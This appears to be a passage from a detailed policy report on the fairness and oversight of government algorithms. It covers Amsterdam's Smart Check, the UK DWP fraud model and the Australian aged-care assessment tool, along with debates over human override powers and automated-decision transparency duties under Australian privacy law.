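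The reversal is less certain than it sounds, because 1,600 applications is a small number for comparing groups. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22 per cent higher. But the 95 per cent interval would run from 7 per cent lower to 62 per cent higher, so chance could explain the difference. The pilot is still good evidence that success on old data doesn't guarantee fairness in use. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so the population was very different when the model went live.

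*Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch algorithm register, still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city wrote that before the pilot. Anyone relying on a published fairness claim should check which data it came from and whether the agency has tested the system since.

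### The United Kingdom's fraud model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) still uses its machine-learning model. People waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can request a repayable advance. Since 2021 the model has scored these requests for fraud risk, and an official decides the ones it flags.

The first known fairness analysis by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) dates from February 2024. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information law with the details blacked out. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP had not analysed race or sex, but reported "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" because officials made the final decisions.

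The second analysis, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests made from April 2024 to March 2025 and gives figures. DWP compared groups by selection rate (how likely the model was to refer them) and precision (how likely an official was to refuse the advance after a referral). It expressed each measure as a ratio to the largest group's figure, and called a ratio "notable" if it fell outside 0.80 to 1.25.

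| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 | 0.24 |
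| Reported an illness | Did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 for people aged 66 and over is based on only 0.1 per cent of the data, and people that age can claim only in unusual circumstances. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying, because the model referred them 2.8 times as often as the comparison group and those referrals were little more than half as likely to be right.

Precision was almost equal for non-UK nationals, so the model was fair on that measure, but it was not fair on Amsterdam's. If the model refers a group 2.27 times as often and those referrals are no more likely to be correct, it must wrongly refer that group at least 2.27 times as often. DWP did not report this comparison, although wrong referrals are the main harm to honest claimants.

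DWP treated a result as good if both ratios moved in the same direction, which is a weak test. Couples passed because the model referred them less often and those referrals were less often right. But a ratio of 0.24 means that a referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be right as a referral of a single person. If more than about a fifth of the referrals of single people were right, the model wrongly referred couples more often than single people. DWP published only the ratios, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

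As one useful precaution, the department mixed in some low-risk requests and did not tell officials which ones the model had rated as risky, so they had less reason to agree with it automatically. The department judged concerns about discrimination to be "minimal" and kept the model, but promised to retrain it because the results for some age groups and for non-UK nationals were inconsistent.

The 2025 analysis also describes age as the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could measure, and states that nationality is not protected. That is hard to reconcile with the UK's Equality Act, which defines race to include nationality. The 2024 analysis treated nationality as protected.

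The model's benefits look modest beside these disparities. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reported that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. DWP replied that the model was three times better than random selection at finding fraud risk. In Australia, savings this small would make it harder for an agency to argue that disadvantaging one group was reasonable.

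The UK's Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in the UK, has since decided to take no further action over possible nationality bias in the model. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) bases this decision partly on classified information showing that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. This rules out the most obvious kind of direct discrimination, but it doesn't explain the ratio of 2.27, and Amsterdam's first model was biased against foreigners even though it didn't use nationality.

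The retrained model's results would be better evidence. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), written to MPs on 10 July 2026, covers the model's effectiveness. In October, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and stated that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That wording seems not to cover a model that refers requests to an official for review. A month later, DWP was testing another model, which chooses existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

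### Australian tests and missing data

Australian agencies have less reason to publish figures like these. The Digital Transformation Agency's impact assessment for AI covers how an agency defines and measures fairness, but the agency doesn't have to publish its answers. In a 2020 technical paper, the Australian Human Rights Commission, the Gradient Institute and other partners used invented data to simulate an electricity company that relied on AI to choose which customers to offer its products, and compared ways of correcting the unfair results. A simulation like this is useful for teaching staff how bias arises, but it can't show whether any real agency's system is fair.

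An agency that wants to run a real test may not know who belongs to which group. It usually has people's ages, but it may have no record of their ethnicity, and may know about a disability only if it affects the payment. DWP had the same problem because its equality questions are optional. It would not analyse a characteristic unless at least 70 per cent of the people concerned had answered, and too few of those referred by the model had. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", as Trendall reported. The 70 per cent rule makes statistical sense, because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But if an agency treats missing data as a reason to keep using a system untested, it has an incentive never to collect the data.

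Under the Privacy Act, agencies generally need consent to collect sensitive information such as ethnicity and health, and people who fear a fraud investigation may not want to give it to the investigating agency. An independent body could instead hold this information and match it to the system's results. The Australian Bureau of Statistics already links census and social security records for research, and might be able to do this without telling the agency anything about individuals. In Amsterdam, privacy law prevented the city from giving Lighthouse individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. With that method, outsiders have to trust the agency's numbers.

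Another difficulty is that error rates for small groups are uncertain. In the worked example, the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 innocent people in group A, and the 95 per cent interval for that rate is about 8 to 12 per cent. If a group had only 50 innocent people and the model wrongly flagged five, the rate would again be 10 per cent, but the interval would be about 4 to 21 per cent. The agency couldn't tell whether people in that group were wrongly flagged much less often than average or twice as often, so a result of "no significant difference" wouldn't show that the group was treated fairly. The agency can combine several years of data or check every case in the group, and it should publish the interval.

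Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller still. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that a model adjusted to be fair to migrants overall could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. An agency should choose a few combinations in advance rather than test them all, because about one in 20 comparisons will look significant by chance.

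### Indigenous people's say over their data

For Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, who holds the data is also a question of authority. Maiam nayri Wingara, an Indigenous data sovereignty collective, has argued since 2018 that Indigenous people have the right to decide what data governments collect about them, and how and why governments use it. Part of the concern is that governments have long used such data to describe communities mainly by their problems. In its 2024 Framework for Governance of Indigenous Data, the federal government asked agencies to work in partnership with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people on data about them, which is less than the collective has argued for.

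This can conflict with fairness testing, which requires some record of who is Indigenous. The Parliament of Australia chapter includes a warning from the Queensland Nurses and Midwives Union that healthcare AI with too little data on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people may misdiagnose them or suggest inappropriate care. But a community could reasonably refuse to have Indigenous status added to a welfare file if the agency might later use it to target investigations.

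An agency should therefore approach Indigenous organisations before it designs the test. The agency and the organisations would need to agree on the purpose, who can see the data, and what happens if the results are bad. The organisations may also spot errors that an agency would miss. For example, a program that treats several adults at one address as a sign of fraud could repeatedly flag extended families who share a house. Agencies should return the results to the communities concerned and not publish figures so detailed that people in a small town can recognise each other.

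Consultation has to be able to change the outcome. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables in its model and leave out age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the pilot.

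### The objection that people are biased too

Defenders of automation reply that officials are biased too, and that nobody tests them. Professor Anton van den Hengel argued before the Senate committee on AI that tests can accurately measure bias in a machine but not in a person. Monash University similarly argued that bias in AI is easier to identify and so quicker to fix.

Amsterdam's results support the first half of this argument. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When it cancelled Smart Check, it went back to the caseworkers' process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that this was also a choice, and that the process had its own biases. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

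The second half is weaker. The city found the model's bias easily, but its correction did not last. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society told the committee that controlling bias only in a system's output "has not yet proven effective", even for the largest technology companies. An agency also can't detect a system's bias through testing if it has no data on the people affected, as DWP found.

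One prejudiced officer affects only the people whose files she handles, and a colleague might decide the same case differently. Deakin Law School warned the committee that algorithms can turn violations that would otherwise affect a few people into systemic ones. But an agency can correct one program faster than it can retrain thousands of officers, provided someone is measuring the results.

The fairest test compares the new system with the officials it would replace, using the same measure on the same cases. An agency that cites human bias as a reason to automate should therefore measure that bias before the launch, while officials still make the decisions. If the system is fairer overall but worse for one group, the agency still has to justify that group's treatment, because a benefit to everyone else is not in itself a defence under discrimination law.

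## Giving an official the power to change the result

Finding a wrong or unfair result helps the person affected only if somebody can change it. Tim Ayres said in July that there should be "always a person" in the chain of decision-making. That person might have any of four roles, so his assurance does not establish that anyone can change the result.

| What the official may do | What she can put right |
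|---|---|
| Enter the data | Wrong facts, if she notices them before the system runs |
| Sign the result | Wrong facts, if signing involves checking them |
| Ask for a second look | Whatever the second person has power to change, after a wait |
| Replace the result (override) | Wrong facts, a rule that doesn't suit the case, and circumstances the system has no field for |

An agency could call any of these human oversight, but only an override lets the official who knows the case act when she thinks the system got it wrong. The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) for home care involves people in all four ways. The political fight over the tool in 2026 was about how little power officials still had to override it.

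### From an interview to a funding level

Support at Home has been the main federal program for ongoing care in older people's homes since 1 November 2025. An assessor from an organisation contracted by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing first interviews the applicant. The process can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, and assessors do about 24 per cent of assessments by telephone. Officials gave these figures to a Senate committee in April 2026, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

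The assessor enters the answers into the IAT. If they suggest a particular problem, she also uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tests and questionnaires. These include scales for incontinence and depression, a test of mobility, and a test of memory and thinking designed with Aboriginal people in the Kimberley. Many applicants take only a few of them. In a 2023 trial, fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the depression scale or either of the incontinence scales, according to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law.

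An algorithm then works out the funding level in three stages:

1. It identifies what the person can and cannot do.
2. It takes account of how well her needs are already being met, for example by a daughter who helps her shower.
3. It checks for "compounding factors", which make her care more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

The third stage uses regression equations, formulas that give each factor a weight estimated from data. In a much simplified, invented example, memory loss might add three points, repeated falls two and depression one, and a total of four or more would move the person up a level. The department built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments, but it doesn't learn from new applicants, so the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes it as rules-based.

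The result is one of eight Support at Home levels, a place in a more basic program, or no ongoing home support. When the program started, the levels were worth about $10,700 to $78,100 a year, according to *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide from Mable, a company that connects clients with care workers.

Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm doesn't use them. The notes help the assessor write a support plan after the algorithm has set the funding. If a man's wife provides most of his care and is about to have surgery, the assessor can write that down, but it will change his funding level only if one of the scored questions covers it.

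A separate algorithm determines how soon the person gets a place. The Aged Care Rules 2025 (Federal Register of Legislation, September 2025 version) give two points for an urgent need for services. They give one point each for living alone, having a cognitive impairment, being Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, being homeless or at risk of it, and having waited more than six months in a small rural town or remote area. Five points make a case Urgent, four High, two or three Medium, and fewer than two Standard.

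A woman with dementia who lives alone in Sydney and urgently needs help therefore has four points. Under the table, her case can be rated Urgent only if she is also Indigenous or at risk of homelessness. An assessor who thought she could not safely wait could not add points for that, because her four already include the two available for it.

### Who makes the decision

The Aged Care Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) gives the department's secretary, whom it calls the "System Governor", the power to set each person's level. The secretary must follow any "criteria, methods or procedures" in the rules when setting the level. Officials called assessment delegates hold this power on the secretary's behalf.

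The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has described the delegates' role in different ways. In an internal email of October 2025, an official wrote that delegates would make the decisions "in practice", using the information in the IAT. The department's *Statement on automated administration actions*, published that December, describes decisions on the level of ongoing home support as automated and contrasts them with others that a delegate makes. In April 2026, Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary, told the Senate committee that the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately represent the person. Senator David Pocock asked what the point was of a delegate who couldn't change the result.

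Atkinson called the delegate a "check and balance", and she is useful if she catches a wrongly recorded answer. But she only signs the result, because the law does not let her choose the level. This differs from the job seekers' cancelled payments, where the system ignored a discretion that Parliament had given officials. With the IAT, Parliament told the secretary to follow the rules, so the objection is mainly to the policy that Parliament and the government chose.

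The Act requires the secretary to change a level if the assessment was "incorrect or inaccurate", or if the decision was incorrect for any other reason. The change applies from the original date. The Act forbids changes under that section in any other circumstances. The most natural reading is that a decision is incorrect when the prescribed rules, properly applied, would have produced a different one. On that reading, if every answer about a widow is accurate and the algorithm puts her at level 3, a delegate cannot use the section to move her to level 5, even if the delegate is certain that she needs it.

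The widow has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. The Act provides for a new assessment as part of this, which may produce different answers, but a reviewer who agrees with the original answers would also have no obvious way to place her at level 5. She may also struggle to argue her case, because the Act doesn't require the notice of her level to include reasons, though it does require them in a notice about priority. The notice of her level must state the level, its starting date and how to seek reconsideration.

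### How assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the tool in its first trial, which Flinders University oversaw in 2022 with actors playing older people. A national trial in 2023 collected 22,002 assessments in three months. The department then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data was good enough to build a classification system.

Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside officials' funding decisions. It advised that it would be prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it directly affect funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

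Officials told the Senate committee that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which was released in May 2024. The department has since pointed to more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that helped it improve the algorithm, but the government made its decision before those assessments. The department tested the questions thoroughly and revised the algorithm, so critics who complain that it had no trial are only partly right. However, the evidence came from earlier versions of the tool and from a period when different legislation applied.

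Many assessors seem to have learned of the change at the last moment. The department drafted a notice for 31 October 2025, the day before the launch, announcing that a new edition of the assessment manual would "clarify" when assessors could override the result. They could still override it to recommend short-term restorative care, end-of-life care, care after a hospital stay, or residential care, but not to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

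The department's briefing shows that this was more than a clarification. The department expected a question beginning, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". It suggested answering that assessors would still use their judgement when completing the tool, and that the department would monitor the algorithm. Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant who served on a working group that helped design the IAT, called the result a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended, according to HelloCare (2026).

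The override button stayed in the software, but anyone who used it had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and follow up with organisations that departed from the guidance. The monitoring was meant to stop overrides, but it could also have shown where assessors thought the algorithm was wrong. At the April hearing, officials couldn't tell the committee how often delegates had challenged a result.

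### The growth in requests for review

The department received 170 requests for review in 2024–25 and 989 in the first five months of the new system, according to David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, an opposition MP's account of Senate hearing evidence. That is a rise from about 14 a month to almost 200. At the hearing on 1 April (dated from Parliament of Australia's *Public Hearings*), officials gave a lower figure of around 800 for decisions made by assessment organisations. The two counts may cover slightly different requests or dates.

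Some of the rise reflects an increase in assessments. Aged Care Insite reported in August that Sam Rae, the Aged Care Minister, put the total for the first half of 2026 at around 250,000. If the pace was similar from November, there were about 200,000 assessments in those five months, roughly as many as the department cited for all of 2024–25. On these rough figures, the rate of requests rose nearly sixfold, to about one for every 200 assessments.

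Outcomes are harder to interpret. By the April hearing, the department had finished 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13 per cent. The Aged Care Guide gave later figures while the override bill was before the Senate:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 24 per cent of all 541 decisions, and 59 per cent of the 224 that they either upheld or changed. As with any appeal figures, neither percentage is the algorithm's error rate. The figures also don't show whether decisions were changed because of wrong answers in the form or faults in the rules. But the high success rate among concluded reviews is a strong reason to check a random sample of the decisions nobody disputed.

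### The argument over consistency

Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible for home support, argued that under the old system people with similar clinical needs got very different packages, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, he said, about 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages were at level four, then the highest level, but in some jurisdictions as many as 60 per cent were. He also thought some people had received more than they needed, citing $4 billion in unspent package funds.

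The regional gap is good evidence of a problem. Frailer populations might explain part of it, but probably not a rate more than twice the usual one. The unspent money is weaker evidence, since people may also underspend when no carer is available or when they are saving for a bad month. Pugh's argument is about equal treatment as well as cost. Funding is limited, so generous assessments in one town can lengthen waits in another. Ministers also defend the system as faster, which matters because about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the audit office.

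Critics of the IAT reply that it can treat people consistently and still give all of them too little. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, gave the government more than 150 examples of results it considered incorrect, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, whose member organisations help people with complaints, wanted the algorithm redesigned to protect older people's rights. In July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the IAT among several settings that may undermine the program's aim of helping people stay at home. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners described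 human oversight, transparency and review as essential, but did not call for any particular form of override.

The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* describes how the department has attributed some wrong results to what assessors enter. Data entry does cause errors, especially when an applicant is too proud to say over the telephone that she needs help. But under this explanation, assessors are responsible for results they have no power to change, and it cannot account for a bad result from accurate answers.

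Some critics liken the IAT to Robodebt, including Peter Willcocks, who sits on a panel that advises the government on aged care. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reasonably objects that an assessor still interviews each applicant, and argues that computer-guided budgets for people with disability are closer to Robodebt. The IAT also has a legal basis that Robodebt lacked. But under both the IAT and Robodebt, staff who could see that a result was wrong had no power to correct it.

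Both sides' arguments depend on how often the algorithm gives a level that a careful, independent assessment would not. Nobody appears to have published that figure. Removing the override made decisions more consistent, but it left few mistakes uncorrected if the figure is one case in 1,000 and many if it is one in 20.

### Do errors in 11 tools compound?

A critic argued in Aged Care Insite that each of the IAT's 11 tools has an error rate and that these rates compound when the tools are combined. For example, if each tool gives a wrong result 5 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 11 are right is 0.95 to the power of 11, or about 57 per cent. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 43 per cent.

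The share of funding levels that are wrong would be lower than 43 per cent, because most applicants don't take all 11 tests and many errors would be too small to move anyone across the line between two levels. With four tests, the chance of an error falls to about 19 per cent. If one error in five changed the level, the chance of a wrong level from this cause would be about 10 per cent with 11 tests and 4 per cent with four. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for the IAT, because the 5 per cent and the one in five are both assumptions.

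It is also doubtful that the errors are independent. A woman who plays down her difficulties may do so in every test, and a poor telephone line affects the whole interview. Fewer people would then have errors, but each could have several, all understating the care they need. Such errors are more likely to change a funding level than scattered ones, which may cancel out. An experienced assessor might also notice them, for instance when an applicant says she cooks every day but there is no food in the house.

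More seriously, the critic also found no studies of how well the combined assessment predicts the services people need. Even if all eleven tests are good, the algorithm can set the wrong funding level by weighting them badly.

### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the government's narrower route

The Commonwealth Ombudsman had already warned agencies about relying on automated results. The warning came in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), a report on a man's dealings with Home Affairs over protection visas for his family. According to its subtitle, agencies "need to be willing to check automated decisions". In April 2026 the Ombudsman announced an investigation of the IAT.

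In findings released on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The public could not tell from the information available how answers led to results. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with the two Robodebt recommendations on automated decisions, and said that without more transparency the IAT was a "technological black box".

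A year earlier, a department official had written in an email about the first of those recommendations that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are fair, because the formulas are simple enough for an expert to check but outsiders didn't have them. The rules set out the first two stages of the algorithm but omit the equations for the third. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

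The investigation supports the critics' complaints about secrecy and the lack of an override, but not their claim that the tool systematically underestimates needs, because it did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act.

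The Senate had gone further on 2 July, when it passed a bill to restore the override, as the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) records. The Greens, the Coalition and Pocock sponsored it together. The bill would:

- let qualified assessors overturn a result they believe understates someone's needs or priority
- require decision notices to be more transparent
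- allow backdated reassessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025.

The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority, to become law. In late October, assessors still had no authority to replace the tool's results.

The bill's override is mainly a way to increase funding. This is understandable, because its sponsors were responding to people who had received too little. But the override would do nothing about overfunding, and the total cost could only rise. If the government's figures on regional differences are right, it could also bring some of those differences back. Letting assessors lower funding as well as raise it would be fairer, though they would need protection from pressure to use the override to cut budgets.

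The government's alternative is an escalation route for people with particularly complex needs. It expects to open the route in January 2027, for use in exceptional circumstances. It has also promised an independent review of both algorithms, with a report published in the first half of 2027. The value of the new route depends on who can ask for a second look, how long it takes and whether the second official may choose a different level. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called it a step in the right direction but wanted details of the appeal pathways and the role of advocates.

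The route also has to be able to handle enough cases. If the tool makes 250,000 assessments every six months and 1 per cent produce an unsuitable result, 5,000 people a year would need it. A small panel could not hear that many cases quickly, and defining "exceptional" narrowly enough to keep the numbers manageable would exclude people whose results were wrong in ordinary ways.

The government had already made a special arrangement for people with motor neurone disease and set up a temporary system of double assessments. Anne Ruston, the Coalition's health spokeswoman, argued from this that "Either the IAT works, or it doesn't." But a tool can work for most people and fail those with a rare, fast-moving disease. The government can write an exception only for a condition it already knows the tool handles badly, which is a good reason for a general override.

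### Do officials use an override well?

Restoring the power won't help much if officials rarely use it or use it badly. Recent experiments suggest both are risks, although several involved professionals outside government.

Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination*, ran an experiment for the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system, which they could reject. Some got advice from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override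 the AI's advice.

Training in AI may not be enough to solve this. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the other doctors. The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients, but the bad advice lowered scores even though the doctors knew they could ignore it.

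An earlier Dutch study, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), is more encouraging about officials. It tested 1,345 civil servants and found no sign that they followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. The experiment took place soon after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so the participants may have been unusually wary. The result also doesn't show that they were good at spotting bad advice from either source.

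Officials can make the opposite mistake and overrule a system that was right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When overriding, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better, and the study found signs that they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Bail is easier to study than home care because researchers can check whether a released defendant got into trouble, whereas nobody can directly observe how much care a person needed.

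Child-protection call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when a technical fault caused a screening tool to show some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding a score needed a supervisor's approval. The workers had information about the family from the call and other records, and could see that some scores did not fit.

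IAT assessors are more like those call workers than like people judging a written case. They have talked to the applicant, often at home, and they know things the algorithm does not use, including everything in their own notes. This is the best argument for giving them an override. The argument is weaker for telephone assessments and for a delegate who sees only the completed form. It also does not rebut the government's point that assessors with the same information may still disagree.

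### Making an override work

The simplest requirement is enough time to reconsider the case. A delegate with five minutes for each case can check that a form is complete but can't reconsider a three-hour interview. An agency that counts how many cases each official clears should leave out the time spent on overrides, or it will penalise officials who make them.

Making officials think before they see the answer also helps. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of doing this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did. Participants liked these methods less, so an agency should expect staff to complain and shouldn't treat the complaints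 as proof that the design is bad.

Training should cover the system's known weak points. An IAT assessor would learn more from 20 real cases in which the tool gave a poor result than from a general course on AI. Telling staff how many planted errors they caught in test cases would also help.

Officials should record a short reason for each override, naming the fact that the system missed or assessed wrongly. A colleague can check "husband, the main carer, enters hospital on 4 May", but "client needs more help" is too vague. Reasons also help the agency improve the system. For example, if 40 assessors mention a carer's illness, the form needs a question about it. The agency should also ask for reasons from a sample of officials who accept the result. If only overrides require extra writing, busy staff will accept nearly everything.

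The override rate alone is little evidence of whether the power works. Suppose an algorithm gets 50 of 1,000 levels wrong. Delegates override 60 results, correcting 30 of the wrong ones and spoiling 30 that were right. There are still 50 wrong levels, even though the 6 per cent override rate looks like healthy scrutiny. A rate near zero could mean that the algorithm is excellent or that delegates are afraid to override it. To find out whether overrides improve results, the agency has to compare a random sample of overridden and accepted results with reference decisions. It should also break the figures down by assessor and region, because a team that raises half its clients by two levels may be bringing back the inconsistency that the government wanted to remove.

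The department could start collecting some of this evidence before any law changes. In a random sample of interviews, assessors could record the level they would choose and then run the algorithm. A second assessor could do the same after a separate interview with the same person. The algorithm's result would still stand, so assessors would not need the power to override it. The department would learn how often assessors disagree with the tool and with each other, which neither side of the argument now knows.

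## Telling people, giving reasons and reviewing decisions

Suppose Nadia claims a federal housing payment for people who earned no more than $1,000 in the last fortnight. She earned $640 at a bakery. The payroll data lists the bakery under both its trading name and its company name, so the agency's program counts her pay twice, arrives at $1,280 and refuses the claim. To get her money, Nadia has to learn that a computer was involved, find out why it refused her and have somebody reconsider the decision. The agency then has to find everyone else whose pay it counted twice.

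### Learning that a computer was used

No general federal law makes an agency tell Nadia that a program decided her claim. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act requires something weaker, which is a description in the agency's privacy policy. Parliament added this duty in 2024 as Australian Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9. It binds businesses as well as federal agencies, and it applies if:

- the agency has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it
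- the decision "could reasonably be expected" to affect someone's rights or interests significantly
- the program uses personal information about that person.

Refusing or failing to decide counts as a decision, and decisions in the person's favour are also included. The duty covers decisions made after it starts, even if the agency collected the data earlier, according to *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

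The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy and freedom of information, consulted on the duty in May. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) interprets "computer program" to include fixed rules and ordinary office software, so the duty covers many systems that the federal AI policy leaves out.

When a person makes the final decision, the duty depends on whether the program's output was a key factor. The issues paper contrasts two spreadsheets. One scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, and staff use the score to decide whom to call back first, so the duty applies. The other only calculates an age from a date of birth, which the OAIC regards as directly but not substantially related to a decision. That view is doubtful for a payment that depends only on being over 18, because the calculated age settles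 the claim and a mistake in counting whole years would produce a wrong refusal.

The OAIC published its guidance on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that an official's sign-off doesn't exempt a system from the duty. Whether the duty applies depends on how heavily the official relies on the output, whether they can override it, and how closely the program is built into the process. Using AI to summarise a document generally falls outside the duty, unless the summary substantially informs a significant decision. An agency whose officials decide claims based on AI summaries should assume it is covered.

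Nadia's refusal plainly meets all three conditions. The privacy policy must then describe the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone, and the kinds in which it does a substantial part of the work. An agency could write:

> We use information about your income, address and household to decide claims for housing payments. A computer program makes some of these decisions without an officer.

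This would probably be enough, but Nadia would have to look for it, and she still wouldn't know whether the program had decided her own claim, let alone that it had counted her pay twice. A similar entry for Robodebt could have disclosed the use of tax office data to calculate debts but omitted the averaging.

The OAIC explains in its issues paper that the duty creates no right to request information or contest a decision, and no obligation to notify anyone. Western Australia's law has gone further since 1 July 2026, requiring the state bodies it regulates to notify people about significant automated decisions that use their personal information, explain on request how the automation works, and let them ask for human intervention. In the OAIC's research, 89 per cent of Australians thought they should have a right to know when automated decision-making that could affect them uses their personal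 information.

### What agencies already have to publish

Agencies also have an older duty, under the Freedom of Information Act, to publish the "operational information" they use in making decisions that affect the public. In October 2025, the OAIC tested whether an ordinary person could learn about ADM this way. It identified 64 statutes that authorise ADM and the 23 agencies that can use those powers, then ran simple searches on the agencies' websites. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* gives the results:

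| What the agency published about its own ADM | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Stated that it used ADM in decisions | 4 |
| Referred to ADM without confirming that it used it | 9 |
| Did not mention it | 10 |
| Published a policy or guidelines on using it | 0 |

The four agencies that disclosed using ADM were the Australian Taxation Office, Services Australia, the Department of Veterans' Affairs and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. None clearly explained how it used ADM. Services Australia came closest to notifying individuals, because the privacy notices it gives people when collecting their information mention ADM where a service may use it.

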